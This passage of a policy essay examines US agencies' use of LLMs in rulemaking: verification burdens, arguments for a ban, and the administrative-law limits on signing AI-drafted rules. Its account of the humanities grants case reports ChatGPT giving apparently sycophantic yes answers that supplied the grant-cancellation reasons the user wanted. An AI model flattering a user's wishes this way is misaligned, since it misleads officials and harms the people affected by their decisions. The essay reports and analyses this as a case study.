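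Jones and Ünel suggest asking the AI for several options. They think an agency that picks one of three standards after reading the advantages and disadvantages of each may be on firmer legal ground than one that adopts a single AI proposal without further explanation. This leaves the official a real choice, provided that staff are free to add a fourth option to the model's three.

### When checking costs as much as the work

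Ascher's most important rule is that agencies should not use an LLM's output when checking it would take about as much effort as doing the analysis themselves. His example is a lawyer asking an LLM whether a proposed regulation is consistent with past court decisions. The lawyer can check a claim that the regulation fits one named case by reading the opinion and comparing it with the regulation. Checking a claim that it fits every relevant precedent would require finding all of those precedents, which is the research the LLM was meant to save.

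This claim is hard to check because of its form more than its subject. A lawyer who asks an AI for cases that conflict with the rule can check each one it lists. An empty list would prove little, but any real conflict is useful. Staff can often make a task checkable by asking for examples instead of an overall verdict.

SweetREX mostly produced verdicts, such as a YES or NO under "Statutorily Required." A YES is fairly easy to check if the explanation names the provision that requires the section. A NO is harder to check because it means that nothing in the law requires the section, so a reviewer would have to read every statute that might. Yet accepting a NO took HUD's reviewers almost no work.

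Public comments are a harder case, which Ascher does not resolve. Staff might have to read thousands of comments to confirm that a summary omits nothing significant. He suggests running the LLM on the comments from an old rulemaking and comparing the result with the agency's own analysis, or checking whether a new summary covers comments that staff already regard as significant. Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, propose a related test for automated decisions in general, in which an agency sets aside a random group of cases for people to decide and compares the results.

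Random samples are better at measuring common errors than at finding rare ones. If staff read a random 500 of 50,000 comments, they can estimate well how often the tool mislabels a comment. But if the tool has missed one comment with a decisive objection, the sample has only a 1% chance of including it, and a court could strike down the rule because of that comment. Ascher's check on comments that staff already think are significant helps with those from known experts and trade associations, but does little for an unknown engineer who has spotted a flaw.

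Where checking is practical, Ascher would match the amount of checking to the harm a mistake could cause. Work that directly shapes what a regulation requires would get extra review, for example by senior staff. He also warns that staff may be especially likely to skip checks on internal work, such as background research. An unpublished literature summary can still determine which options an agency considers, and outsiders never get the chance to correct it.

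### Coglianese on validated tools

Coglianese is more optimistic than Ascher about automation but just as sceptical of chatbots. In *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, he writes that there is almost certainly nothing inherently unlawful about an agency relying on a well-trained, validated AI tool, even, in theory, to help make policy. Validation means showing that the tool works as intended and achieves its purpose. He also predicts that courts would almost certainly find it arbitrary and capricious for an agency to deliberately refuse to use a tool it knew did better than its staff.

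Coglianese wants agencies to judge AI tools against the people who do the work now, who get tired and have biases of their own. His report for ACUS, *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, describes the choice as one between digital algorithms and human ones. By this reasoning, an agency that tests an LLM's comment summaries should test its contractors' summaries the same way.

Validating an AI tool is easiest when the task is narrow and the agency repeats it many times. *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) cites the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which uses AI to categorise injury reports from more than 200,000 businesses. Staff can label some of the reports themselves and count how often the tool's labels match theirs. Coglianese and Lai recommend running a new tool alongside people at first, publishing the validation data and testing again after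 every upgrade. An agency using an LLM would need to retest regularly, because vendors often replace their models and a change of prompt can alter the results as much as a new model.

An AI tool has no track record on a decision that an agency makes only once. When Coglianese asked ChatGPT whether the Environmental Protection Agency should tighten its national limit on ozone, it confidently recommended cutting the limit from 70 parts per billion to 60. The agency generally sets one national standard per pollutant, so nobody can score the answer against past cases. To defend it in court, officials would have to review the health evidence, compare alternatives and explain their choice, as agencies already do. Coglianese thus ends up close to Ascher's rule, because officials can check the recommendation only by doing that analysis themselves.

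Coglianese and Lai also require a precisely defined goal, because the machine learning systems they describe can only optimise an objective stated mathematically. LLMs seem to work without one. SweetREX could generate an assessment of whether a section "unduly burdens" small businesses without anyone having defined the phrase, but without a definition there is no correct answer to test the tool against.

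In 2025, DOGE asked an LLM to find Department of Veterans Affairs contracts that were not "directly supporting patient care". The model apparently picked out contracts for critical safety equipment, and the employee who wrote the code later said he would never recommend acting on the code's output. A 2026 model would probably read the contracts better, but their wording still wouldn't show whether hospital staff could do the work themselves.

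Another of Coglianese's claims may not last as well. In July 2025, according to Government Executive (2025), he said that AI tools were generally not good at judging cause and effect, and his 2026 essay adds that tools like ChatGPT do not compare the consequences of policy options. These criticisms apply more to a chatbot answering from its training than to an AI agent that can gather data and build an economic model. Staff would still have to check the agent's work, but they would have an analysis to check instead of a bare opinion.

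The two lawyers differ most over public comments. At a 2026 panel discussion reported by Government Executive, Coglianese said that language-processing software now sorts them "rather effectively", while Ascher is unsure that anyone can verify the summaries. Both may be right, since sorting comments by topic is a repeated task that staff can score, but it is much harder to test whether a summary has left out anything significant.

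### What the review leaves to save

Thorough review could use up the time that AI saves. Ascher himself wrote in February 2026 that an agency starting from an AI draft might need about as much human oversight and judgment as in an ordinary rulemaking. Yuvaraj makes a similar argument about legal practice in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) and the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). He hypothesizes that any gain in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater verification burden, so the tools will often have negligible value. A practitioner's reply in Slaw, *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), objects that Yuvaraj has no new data and that lawyers use AI for the parts of a file where it helps.

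The time saved on a task is the time it takes by hand, minus the time spent on prompting, checking and correcting. Ascher's rule excludes tasks on which checking alone takes as long as the work, so Yuvaraj's paradox mostly describes uses that Ascher would already forbid. The total saving depends on how much of rulemaking passes Ascher's test. For illustration, if checkable tasks took up 40% of staff time and an assistant halved that, the agency would save 20% of staff time, which suggests why someone could favour AI assistance and still disbelieve DOGE's 93% figure.

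Improving rules may be a better reason to use an assistant than saving time. For example, staff could ask an LLM for the strongest objections to a draft and judge each one as they read it. They would lose a few minutes on bad objections, but a good one could save the rule in court.

Ascher's position is weaker on incentives. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers keep checking AI drafts because courts punish those who file invented citations, which makes skipping the check worse for them than doing it. Its evidence is a sanctions case and a court order requiring lawyers to certify their AI use, and it doesn't measure how much checking lawyers do. The logic is still sound, but agency reviewers face nothing comparable. A court may strike down a rule years later, when the reviewer has moved on, and the agency bears the loss. Neither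 Ascher's rules nor ACUS's recommendations bind anyone, so they depend on leaders who want careful review, whereas DOT's general counsel had asked for "good enough".

More accurate models would strengthen the case for less checking for mistakes. If tests show that a model's citations are almost always right, checking every one makes little sense. But officials also review drafts to decide what the policy should be, and a model's accuracy doesn't mean that they made that decision. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, treat substantive human involvement as a minimum partly for this reason. The number of rules also matters, because an agency that makes a tenth as many errors per rule but issues ten times as many rules will publish the same number of mistakes.

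An agency also needs good evidence before it cuts back on human review. Reviewers who rarely find errors may stop looking carefully, and their reports will then make the model seem better than it is. Engstrom and Ho's proposed random sample avoids this because people decide those cases by hand and the agency then compares their decisions with the model's. The agency must therefore keep enough staff who can do the work without AI.

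## The case for keeping AI out of rulemaking

Supervision works only if agency leaders want careful review and keep enough staff to do it, which Public Citizen does not expect. In her May 2026 memo for the group, Skerry opposes agencies' use of AI at every stage of rulemaking, including to search for outdated rules, a use that ACUS recommends. She puts the burden of proof on the agencies, which she says should approach AI "cautiously or not at all" until they have solved the problems and made the risks minimal.

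Skerry's position allows some uses of AI. She distinguishes DOGE's plan to automate most of the process from using AI to sort comments into topics with thorough human checks. In *Trump's AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process*, a shorter post, she opposes only the "unfettered use" of AI. She would also let members of the public use AI to write or edit their comments.

Part of her case rests on the faults of current models, such as invented citations, and will weaken if the models improve. She also likens AI to a phone's predictive text, which understates what models can do in 2026. Her arguments about values and expertise, which several writers who share her view have developed further, would apply even to a model that never made a mistake, so the case for a lasting ban depends mostly on them.

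### Conflicts of value

Regulations often have to trade off goods that have no common measure. In *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI* (February 2026), Orbea and Froude of Democracy Forward imagine a federal policy on shelters for pregnant immigrant teenagers who are in the country without their parents. The Office of Refugee Resettlement, which places these children, would have to decide how restrictive the shelters should be, whether treatment should be supportive or punitive, how fast to vet relatives who might take the girls in, and what reproductive health care to offer. Evidence can inform these choices but can't determine how much each consideration should count. Orbea and Froude think AI should not strike this balance, and probably cannot, because it has no human experience, morals or beliefs to draw on.

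Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could make a moral judgment. Skerry cites the philosopher Martin Peterson of Texas A&M University, who thinks it can only mirror human decisions. The case for a ban does not depend on his being right, because even a model with excellent moral judgment would hold no office. Voters could not remove it, Congress could not question it under oath, and no statute gives it the power to decide what a teenager's liberty is worth.

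Orbea and Froude partly accept the reply that officials can make the value choice and leave only the writing to the model. They worry less about AI where Congress has already made most of the choices, as when it told the Securities and Exchange Commission to make listed companies disclose their use of "conflict minerals" from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They worry more about mandates like the Food and Drug Administration's to reject tobacco products that are not "appropriate for the protection of the public health." They also object less to AI that summarises documents or retrieves facts with their sources. They want courts to examine the riskier uses more closely and sometimes reject them, which is much less than Public Citizen wants.

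Delegating only the prose is hard because the text of a regulation contains many small value choices. Suppose an official decides that the shelters should be less restrictive. Somebody must still define a relative, set a time limit for vetting and say what happens when a family's papers are missing. If the official leaves these points open, the model's draft will fill them in, and readers won't be able to tell which choices were the official's. Those choices may also depend on which model the agency uses. According to AI Frontiers' *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, leading models can differ noticeably in "character" or lean towards a particular political outlook, and the federal government does not measure how their reasoning compares with the public's. An agency that switched vendors could therefore shift its policy slightly without anybody having decided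 to.

Junior staff, who are also unelected, make the choices that instructions leave open today, but a supervisor can ask the lawyer who chose a 30-day vetting period to explain it. An agency could keep some of this oversight by having the model list every choice its instructions left open, then taking the list to the official before asking for a draft. That might be enough for a narrow rule, but the list for a broad rule would be long, and a busy official might approve it without reading it.

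Officials who use AI still have to answer for their choices in court. In the lawsuit over the humanities grants, the government argued that ChatGPT's answers had merely provided "context" for the cancellations. Ascher writes that the court understood this as "It wasn't me; it was ChatGPT" and rejected it because DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and defined the test. But the ruling came the year after the cancellations, and the public learned of the prompt only because of the lawsuit.

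### Drafting as part of deciding

People often discover what is wrong with an idea when they try to explain it. Aida gives the example of a teacher who finds a gap in her own understanding while giving a lesson. Programmers use the same effect when they explain their code, line by line, to a rubber duck. Aida thinks the APA depends on this effect, because an agency that must answer significant comments in writing has to get somebody to think about them. Even when the agency has made up its mind, the employee who writes the defence may find that it does not hold up.

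Dooling has a similar worry. *Robotic rulemaking*, a 2023 Brookings essay she co-wrote, points to a tension between AI drafting and accepted ideas about who should do the government's "thinking work." She told ProPublica in January 2026 that a tool's ability to produce many words does not mean they "add up to a high-quality government decision."

Aida describes a scenario in which HUD uses AI to draft a repeal, analyse the comments and write the final notice, and an employee reviews each document. HUD might look more responsive to the public than ever, because the software could answer more comments individually. Yet it may be that nobody at HUD read even the best comments in full, investigated what they said or discussed them with a colleague. A detailed reply would no longer be fair evidence that a person had considered the comment.

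The agency could also deliberately use AI to make its drafting more closed-minded. An employee told to rebut every critical comment may develop qualms while writing, but a model given the same instruction will probably carry it out. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* raises the same concern about government in general. Civil servants have reason to resist abuses because they have their own values and their own duty to obey the law, whereas developers could build government AI to be "unwaveringly obedient."

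Contractors and junior staff already write first drafts, so the official who signs a rule rarely thinks it through by writing it. This is one reply to the case against AI drafting, but the junior lawyer who writes a draft does think it through and can report problems. Dooling and Potter warn in *Regulatory Body Shops* that relying on contractors threatens the quality of an agency's reasoning and could erode its ability to make rules, although some agencies hire them because they lack staff. If contractors already weaken agency reasoning, their use is a poor argument for AI drafting.

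Defenders of AI can also point out that agencies often commit to a rule before they read any comments. Aida concedes that sunk costs can make staff cling to a proposal but doubts that comments are useless. Courts have a test for whether a final rule differs so much from the proposal that the public must get another chance to comment, and they would hardly need one if agencies never changed their proposals.

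It is less clear how much of the writing helps staff think. Aida argues from common experience and calls the benefit "at least plausible", but she does not measure it. Some text, such as the standard description of a legal procedure, surely takes very little thought. The Brookings essay suggests having AI group and summarise the comments, staff write a rough outline of the responses, and AI put the outline into the style of the Federal Register. Staff would still have to work out an answer to each objection. Aida might reply that an outline is too easy to write, since the flaws in a weak argument may become clear only when staff write it out in full sentences.

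Aida's argument is a good reason for people to write the reasoning on contested points, but not a reason to ban AI, and she does not want a ban. She would let agencies experiment with AI, "even heavily", as long as people do more than review the finished draft. She expects AI to eventually surpass people at some complex predictions, such as which drugs are too dangerous to sell. The rulemaking procedure would then need to change too, for instance by having computer scientists review the model's code.

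Corcoran (2023) names four functions of notice and comment: accuracy, accountability and judicial review, democratic legitimacy, and "the right to be taken seriously." A perfect AI summary of the comments could serve accuracy very well, but it is less clear that commenters are taken seriously if no official reads what they wrote. But an agency with a million comments cannot have an official read each one in any case. Corcoran's remedy is for agencies to make their AI processing transparent, as they are supposed to do with cost-benefit analysis.

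### The official record

The rulemaking record is the body of studies, data and comments on which an agency bases a rule. Outsiders can read it and dispute its contents. Skerry objects that an LLM draws on everything in its training data as well as the record, so it could bring in junk science, fake data or material published to skew a rulemaking. The public cannot rebut a source it does not know the agency used.

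Staff would therefore have to verify every item the model relied on and look for important evidence it missed. Skerry thinks this would probably take longer than having experts build the record themselves, though she gives no measurements. Her reasoning resembles Ascher's rule against using AI when checking the output takes as much effort as doing the work. Ascher applies that rule to each task separately, while Skerry assumes it would rule out AI for the whole record.

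Agencies can reduce the first problem by giving the model a fixed set of documents and requiring a quotation for every factual claim. A clerk or a simple program can then check that each quotation appears in the documents. The model's training will still affect how it interprets the documents and which ones it emphasises, and the documents may be unreliable. Skerry reports that Southern California's air-quality authority rejected a plan to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it. Such comments are part of the rulemaking record, so a model limited to that record would still read them all.

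Orbea and Froude object even to a model that works only from supplied material. They argue that if an agency gives the model all the comments and the files from similar rules and asks for a new proposal, it has handed its duty to reason to a system whose outputs nobody can fully explain. Better control over the model's sources does not answer this objection, which is the same as the one about drafting.

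People also draw on material outside the rulemaking record. Silver values the unwritten institutional knowledge of CFPB staff and lists it among the things an LLM cannot capture. An engineer who remembers why an earlier rule failed is using outside material, which makes the rule better. Finding proper evidence for the idea and putting it in the record is what matters, and the agency can do that whether the idea came from an engineer or a model.

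The case for a total ban seems weakest when AI is used only to check for omissions. Once experts have assembled a record, they could ask a model what they have left out and look up each study it suggests. They would not have to trust the model or let it draft anything. Skerry's fear that reviewers will miss what the model missed does not apply, because people have already done the full search. How often models invent or overlook evidence therefore matters much less for this use than for others.

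### Jobs and public services

Ben Zipperer, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, made the labour argument at a 2026 panel of the Coalition for Sensible Safeguards, a left-leaning alliance of more than 220 organisations. According to Government Executive, he said a company that replaces its workers with AI and sells a worse product will lose sales, but "there's no profitability check on the public sector". Airline passengers, for example, cannot switch to a different aviation regulator.

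Zipperer concluded that only politics can check bad automation in government, but in rulemaking, courts can too. They can strike down a badly reasoned rule, and businesses with money at stake have a strong reason to sue. But a lawsuit only tests the rule and does not restore the jobs of the people who knew how to write a better one.

He also fears that AI will give a "social veneer" to officials' efforts to shrink the government. Events at DOT loosely fit this fear. The department lost almost 4,000 people, about 7% of its workforce, in the first year of Trump's second term, according to federal data that ProPublica cites. More than 100 were attorneys. Mike Horton, the former acting AI chief, said the Gemini plan was not being developed when he left in August 2025. If the cuts were mostly under way by then, AI drafting was not the reason for them, though it may make them easier to cope with.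 Silver, who favours using AI extensively, sees a similar temptation at the CFPB, whose leaders want to push through an ambitious agenda while depriving the agency of money and staff.

Losing staff would also remove the check that Aida describes, since employees with qualms are useful only if they still work at the agency and feel free to speak. Skerry cites a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that DOGE used AI to monitor at least one agency's communications for hostility to Trump. She wants agencies to consult workers and their unions before deploying AI, including on whether it will eliminate their jobs.

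Opponents of a ban reply that understaffing also harms the public, because needed safety rules go unwritten, and that banning AI would not bring back the engineers agencies have lost. *Good Cause for Goodness' Sake*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, argues that notice and comment already drains agencies' resources and gives businesses and other wealthy interests an outsized role. If AI reduced the work of processing comments, a small agency might have more time for people who cannot afford a lawyer.

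Skerry answers that agencies already know which rules the public needs, and that the main obstacle is corporate and political opposition to finishing them. That is a fair objection to using AI to find new subjects for rules, but a weaker reason to ban it from later work, since well-funded opponents can send so many comments that a short-staffed agency will take longer to answer them. Aida adds a more unusual warning that if AI makes the procedure easy to follow, Congress and the courts will have less reason to simplify it, and agencies could end up completing every formality with even less thought.

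Agency leaders who want fewer regulations will use any time AI saves them to repeal rules, so a group like Public Citizen has good reason to oppose AI under the current administration. But a ban would also bind later officials who inherit a depleted staff and want to write new protections.

### Why Public Citizen proposes safeguards anyway

Skerry describes Public Citizen's recommendations as "harm reduction", a public health term for making a practice less dangerous when it is unlikely to be stopped. The Trump administration already uses AI in rulemaking, and she thinks future administrations very likely will too. Congress may also encourage it. A pending House bill, H.R. 67, would build AI into retrospective review and let agencies use it to assess mass comments. Public Citizen and the Coalition for Sensible Safeguards oppose the bill. Asking only for a ban would not address how agencies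 should use AI in the meantime, so Skerry also asks for disclosure, testing and human verification, among other protections.

These demands are closer to a ban than they look. Skerry would not accept an AI-written rule unless people had confirmed that its record was complete, accurate and morally justifiable, and she expects checking the record to take longer than building it by hand. If she is right, an agency that followed her safeguards would save no time by using AI to write rules and would probably stop using it for that. If checking is faster than she expects, the safeguards would permit AI drafting that the group opposes, but only after people had done the checking she considers impractical.

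## Whether a rule drafted by AI is still the agency's decision

Public Citizen wants people to confirm an AI-written rule before an agency issues it, and American courts may already require something similar. An authorised official would still sign a rule that Gemini wrote, and the legal dispute is whether that signature is enough to make the rule the official's decision.

Over the past 90 years, courts have held that the official must actually decide, consider the evidence and the comments, and give real reasons. In principle, then, a rule drafted by AI is not the agency's decision if the official only signs it. In practice, judges can read the reasons but seldom learn how the official arrived at them, so a well-argued rule with an official's signature will usually survive a court challenge. Judges developed these requirements in cases about subordinates, consultants and computer models,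 and lawyers disagree about how they apply to LLMs.

### Passing the decision to someone else

Subdelegation occurs when an official or agency hands over a decision that a statute assigned to them. The leading case is *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to regulations. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to decide which network parts the big local telephone companies must lease to competitors. The commission left part of that decision to state regulators, and the court ruled that it could not. Courts presume that an agency may pass decisions to its own subordinates, but not to outsiders unless Congress has authorised it.

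The court said that an agency can still get facts and advice from outsiders as long as it makes the final decision itself, but that it cannot rubber-stamp their decisions and call them advice.

An LLM fits neither category well. It is not a subordinate official, and although Google is an outsider, nobody at Google decides what DOT's aviation rules should require. An agency would probably argue that an LLM is a tool, and that using a tool does not delegate a decision. That argument is good when staff have chosen a policy and want help writing it up, but poor when the model has picked the rule to repeal and supplied the reason, and a reviewer has only selected AGREE, because then it is hard to name anyone at the agency who made the choice.

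To be safe under *U.S. Telecom*, an agency would need an official with the legal power to settle the main policy questions, and some evidence that this person was free to reject the model's answers. Notes from a meeting where the official rejected a few of the model's proposals would help. If the agency accepted every proposal, challengers would say that nobody had thought about them, though the proposals may simply have been good.

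### What the official has to consider

In the 1930s the Secretary of Agriculture capped the fees that livestock agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents sued, alleging that he had neither heard nor read the evidence or arguments. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that the order would be invalid if this was true, because the "one who decides must hear."

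The Court allowed subordinates to collect, sift and analyse the evidence, and the secretary could get the arguments in writing. But he had to consider the evidence well enough to reach his own conclusion. The statute in that case called for a full hearing, which Congress does not require for most regulations. For ordinary rules, the APA requires only that the agency act after "consideration of the relevant matter presented."

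No court expects a cabinet secretary to read 10,000 comments, so reading an LLM's summary of them is much like reading a staff memo, provided the summary is fair and somebody has checked it. But a secretary who signs an AI-drafted rule without learning what it says or what objections people raised has not considered the rule.

This is much harder to prove in court. When the stockyards dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, the agents' lawyers had questioned the secretary at length about how much of the record he had read and whom he had consulted. The Court said this questioning should never have been allowed, because judges do not have to explain under cross-examination how they reached their decisions, and officials deserve the same respect. Courts also presume that officials have done their jobs properly, which is known as the presumption of regularity. So although the 1936 decision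 forbids officials to sign a rule blindly, the 1941 decision usually prevents challengers from finding out whether they did.

Since *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), courts have made an exception and allowed questions about how an official reached a decision when there is a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the evidence showed that the commerce secretary had decided to add a citizenship question to the census and then looked for a reason. The Supreme Court rejected the reason he gave as contrived.

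Ascher and Lewis think an agency that rubber-stamps an LLM's choice risks the same finding of pretext. The comparison works best when officials have already picked the result and ask the model to justify it, because the published reasons are then not the real ones. If the officials had no view of their own and accepted the model's reasoning, those reasons would be the only ones the agency had. A court could hardly call them a pretext, though it might find them inadequate.

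### Reasons a court will accept

Challengers have more success attacking the reasons themselves. Under *State Farm*, the 1983 seatbelt case, a court can find an agency's reasoning arbitrary and capricious if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, contradicted its own evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of opinion.

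Ascher and Lewis match these to known faults of LLMs. A model that loses track of a long record may contradict the evidence, one that invents a study gives the agency a false reason, and a slanted prompt can make a model play down something important. Newer models can take in much longer documents, so the first fault may matter less now, but slanted prompts are a more lasting danger. In *State Farm*, the government dropped a requirement for automatic seatbelts or airbags because it doubted that the seatbelts would work, and never considered requiring airbags alone. A model asked only to justify the repeal could easily leave out the same alternative.

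An agency using an LLM would thus have to check the draft's factual claims against the record and make sure it addresses the obvious alternatives, as it would with a draft by its own lawyers. *State Farm* does not specify who must write the explanation, but it bars judges from filling gaps in it. If the model has left out a reason, the government's lawyers cannot add one in court.

*Loper Bright* has made mistakes about the statute more serious, because judges now decide for themselves which reading is best. LLMs are good at producing readings that sound reasonable, and many of those would have been good enough when courts still deferred to agencies. Now a court can strike down the whole rule if it finds another reading better, even if the rule's economics are sound.

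The change also makes the use of AI easier to defend in one respect. If the judge alone decides what the statute means, it doesn't matter whether a lawyer or Gemini proposed the correct reading. But under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), judges may still give some weight to an agency's view, depending on how thoroughly the agency considered the question and how consistent it has been. An agency that took its reading from a chatbot would have a weak claim to that weight.

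If an agency repeals a rule only because it believes the statute forbids the rule, and a court finds that the statute permits it, the repeal fails. The court cannot uphold the repeal by supplying its own policy reason. An agency would make this mistake if it treated a NO from SweetREX as a finding that a section was illegal, because NO meant only that no statute required the section.

### Models as evidence

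Agencies have long used mathematical models to predict things like the cost of a pollution limit. In *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA* (1983), a case about lead in petrol, the D.C. Circuit said that an agency must explain a model's assumptions and methods and defend them fully if anyone challenges them. The court would accept a simple model unless the simplification made the agency's conclusions unreasonable.

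An agency can lose in court, though, if it ignores signs that its model is wrong. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used a laboratory test to predict what would leak out of treated waste from aluminium smelters. It kept using the test after learning that the real leakage was worse than predicted, and the D.C. Circuit threw out the standard in *Columbia Falls Aluminum Co. v. EPA* (1998).

Ascher and Lewis argue by analogy that an agency using an LLM in rulemaking must explain how it chose the model, what prompts it used, how it checked the outputs and why it considers them reliable. This would be difficult because, as Jones and Ünel point out, even an LLM's designers often cannot trace the steps behind an output, and staff who ask the model to justify its answer may be unable to confirm that the justification reflects how it got there. The agency would have to offer test results instead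 of an account of the method. These would be useful for measuring how often the model is right, but they would not explain why it gave a particular answer.

The burden should depend on how the agency uses the output. If an LLM classifies 50,000 comments and the preamble reports that 70% of them opposed the rule, the accuracy of that figure depends on the model, and the agency ought to defend it. If staff use an LLM to find cases and then read the cases themselves, the rule relies on the cases, and the agency should not have to defend the search. Ascher and Lewis's standard seems right for classifications and forecasts, but too broad if it covers every use of an LLM in rulemaking.

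They also quote a D.C. Circuit opinion, *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), that leaves "ultimate responsibility" for a policy with "the agency rather than the computer." The EPA had used a computer model of the electricity industry to compare possible limits on sulphur dioxide from new coal plants. The court approved this use and named several safeguards against misuse of such models, including publishing their assumptions, taking comments on them and admitting uncertainty.

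The sentence is the closest thing to an existing rule for LLMs, but the court wrote it 45 years ago about a different kind of model. The EPA's model forecast the effects of each limit, and officials then chose one. It could not recommend a limit or write the preamble. The court therefore had no reason to say how much thought an official must give to a recommendation that comes with its justification already written, and an agency head could accept "ultimate responsibility" for such a document in a single sentence.

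### Summaries and closed minds

An official who never reads the comments depends on whoever summarises them. In *National Small Shipments Traffic Conference v. ICC* (1984), the D.C. Circuit warned the federal freight regulator that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach the duty to consider comments. Ascher and Lewis see the same danger in LLM summaries. They calculate that DOGE's plan allowed about a hundredth of a second of human review per comment, and suggest that this might not be enough.

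They admit that the limits of this rule are far from clear, and it may not add much to the others. If a summary leaves out a significant objection and the preamble never answers it, challengers can win on the missing answer without proving anything about the summary. The 1984 warning matters more when software drafts a reply to every objection for the preamble but the official never hears of the objections. AI makes that more likely because it can draft the replies as easily as the summary. To avoid this, an agency could have staff check the summary against a selection of the comments and give the official the strongest objections in the commenters' own words.

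Courts can also disqualify an official who has prejudged a rule, but only on clear and convincing evidence of an "unalterably closed mind." The D.C. Circuit set that standard in *Association of National Advertisers v. FTC* (1979). The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission had publicly condemned television advertising aimed at children before the commission finished a rulemaking on it, but the court let him take part. Ascher and Lewis know of no case where anyone has met the standard. The Supreme Court has refused to read a general test of open-mindedness into the APA.

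They suggest that AI could change this, because an official with strong opinions can still be persuaded, whereas a model instructed to rebut every comment may be unable to concede that one is right. This is probably their weakest argument. The standard applies to the person who decides, and an official who is free to reject the model's draft can still change their mind. If nobody at the agency is free to reject the draft, the agency has given away the decision, and challengers would do better to rely on *U.S. Telecom*.

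### Whether courts would look behind the reasons

From these cases Ascher and Lewis conclude that the APA can plausibly be read to require substantive human involvement, which would bar an agency from leaving a rulemaking entirely to AI. They argue that Congress made agencies explain themselves because it expected them to reason through the problem first. They call their analysis provisional and apply it only to the extreme case, in which an LLM picks the policy, justifies it and answers the comments while people approve the results. They do not settle how much human involvement is enough when an agency relies less on AI. The EPA, for example, plans to sort comments with AI but says people must supervise the work throughout.

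Jones and Ünel expect much less from the courts. They note that the APA doesn't forbid agencies to use software to gather material or even to recommend a policy. If the final rule shows that the agency considered the evidence, answered the significant comments and gave a coherent explanation, they think a court is unlikely to ask how the agency used AI unless something outside the rule makes the court suspicious. A rule that shows none of this will fail whether or not AI was involved. They warn, however, that a judge who already doubts the agency's reasons may rule against it on learning that an LLM supplied them.

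The two pairs disagree less than they seem to. Ascher and Lewis mostly describe what the law requires, while Jones and Ünel predict what courts will enforce. The two *Morgan* decisions differ in roughly the same way. An agency could violate the requirement that Ascher and Lewis describe and still win its case, just as a secretary who signed without reading could in 1941. That may reassure an agency's litigators, but a conscientious official can't conclude from it that signing an unread rule is lawful.

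Contractors are the best precedent for Jones and Ünel's side. Courts have let agencies pay them to help write rules, and AI mainly adds scale and speed to that work, so it is hard to see why an LLM may not help too. In *United Steelworkers v. Marshall* (1980), lead companies objected that the workplace safety agency had relied heavily on outside consultants when it wrote its limits on workers' exposure to lead. The D.C. Circuit rejected the objection, seeing no reason to make agencies keep huge permanent staffs with expertise in every technical subject.

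But the government's purchasing rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation, limit what this precedent can support. Under them, only government employees may determine what regulations say. Agencies may hire contractors to help develop regulations, but must watch that work more closely. ACUS built on this distinction in its 2022 recommendations on contractors in rulemaking. It asked agencies to publish written policies on which tasks contractors may do, and to keep track internally of what contractors did on each rule.

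These rules cover people and firms under contract, so they do not directly apply when an employee types a question into Gemini. Still, the comparison supports using AI as a helper and counts against letting it set the policy. Few agencies would admit to letting a contractor choose which half of their regulations to repeal, and an agency that relies on the contractor cases to defend its use of AI should expect the same limit. A court can also ask consultants whether they wrote a lead limit on their own initiative or on instructions. With an LLM, the evidence would have to come from the prompts and the employees who wrote them.

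### The humanities grants case

A federal judge in New York has ruled on officials' adoption of a chatbot's reasons as their own, though the case concerned cancelled grants, not rules. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Colleen McMahon (2026) struck down DOGE's April 2025 cancellation of more than 1,400 humanities grants worth over $100 million. Congress had given the power to award these grants to the chair of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a Senate-confirmed official advised by a council of 26 private citizens.

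NEH staff first rated grants from the Biden years for any connection with DEI, environmental justice or "gender ideology". Then two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, took over the review. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or assessed humanities projects. Fox wanted more grants to cancel, so he went back to those that staff had rated as unrelated to any of these subjects.

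Fox asked ChatGPT whether each grant related "at all" to DEI, requesting a factual answer of fewer than 120 characters that began with yes or no. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT would interpret the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a project using special imaging to recover damaged ancient Jewish texts, a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes, and a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs. Judge McMahon suspected that Fox's repeated requests had led ChatGPT to produce the reasons for canceling grants that he seemed to want. This was the judge's inference, not an expert finding, but such sycophancy is well documented.

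Fox added the answers to a spreadsheet and sent it to Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chair. Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written many of the reasons, and he later testified that he did not consider AI suitable for the job. He noticed that some of the reasons made no sense. On 1 April he advised Fox to continue the grants for which the spreadsheet showed no link to DEI, but added that "it's your decision." Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. DOGE wrote the cancellation letters, typed McDonald's signature on them and sent them from an address outside NEH. About 40 grants from the Biden years remained in place.

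McMahon ruled against the government, finding that DOGE had no legal power to cancel the grants, that it had violated the First Amendment by punishing people for their viewpoints, and that it had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by selecting grants based on characteristics such as race and sex.

The ruling on DOGE's power bears most directly on whether an official's signature is enough. The government and McDonald both said that he had made the final decision. McMahon did not believe this, because his emails showed the opposite and he could not explain why some grants were kept when similar ones were cut. In her view, his signature could not make DOGE's decision the NEH's. She called his name on the letters "simply a fig leaf" that made it look as though the right official had acted.

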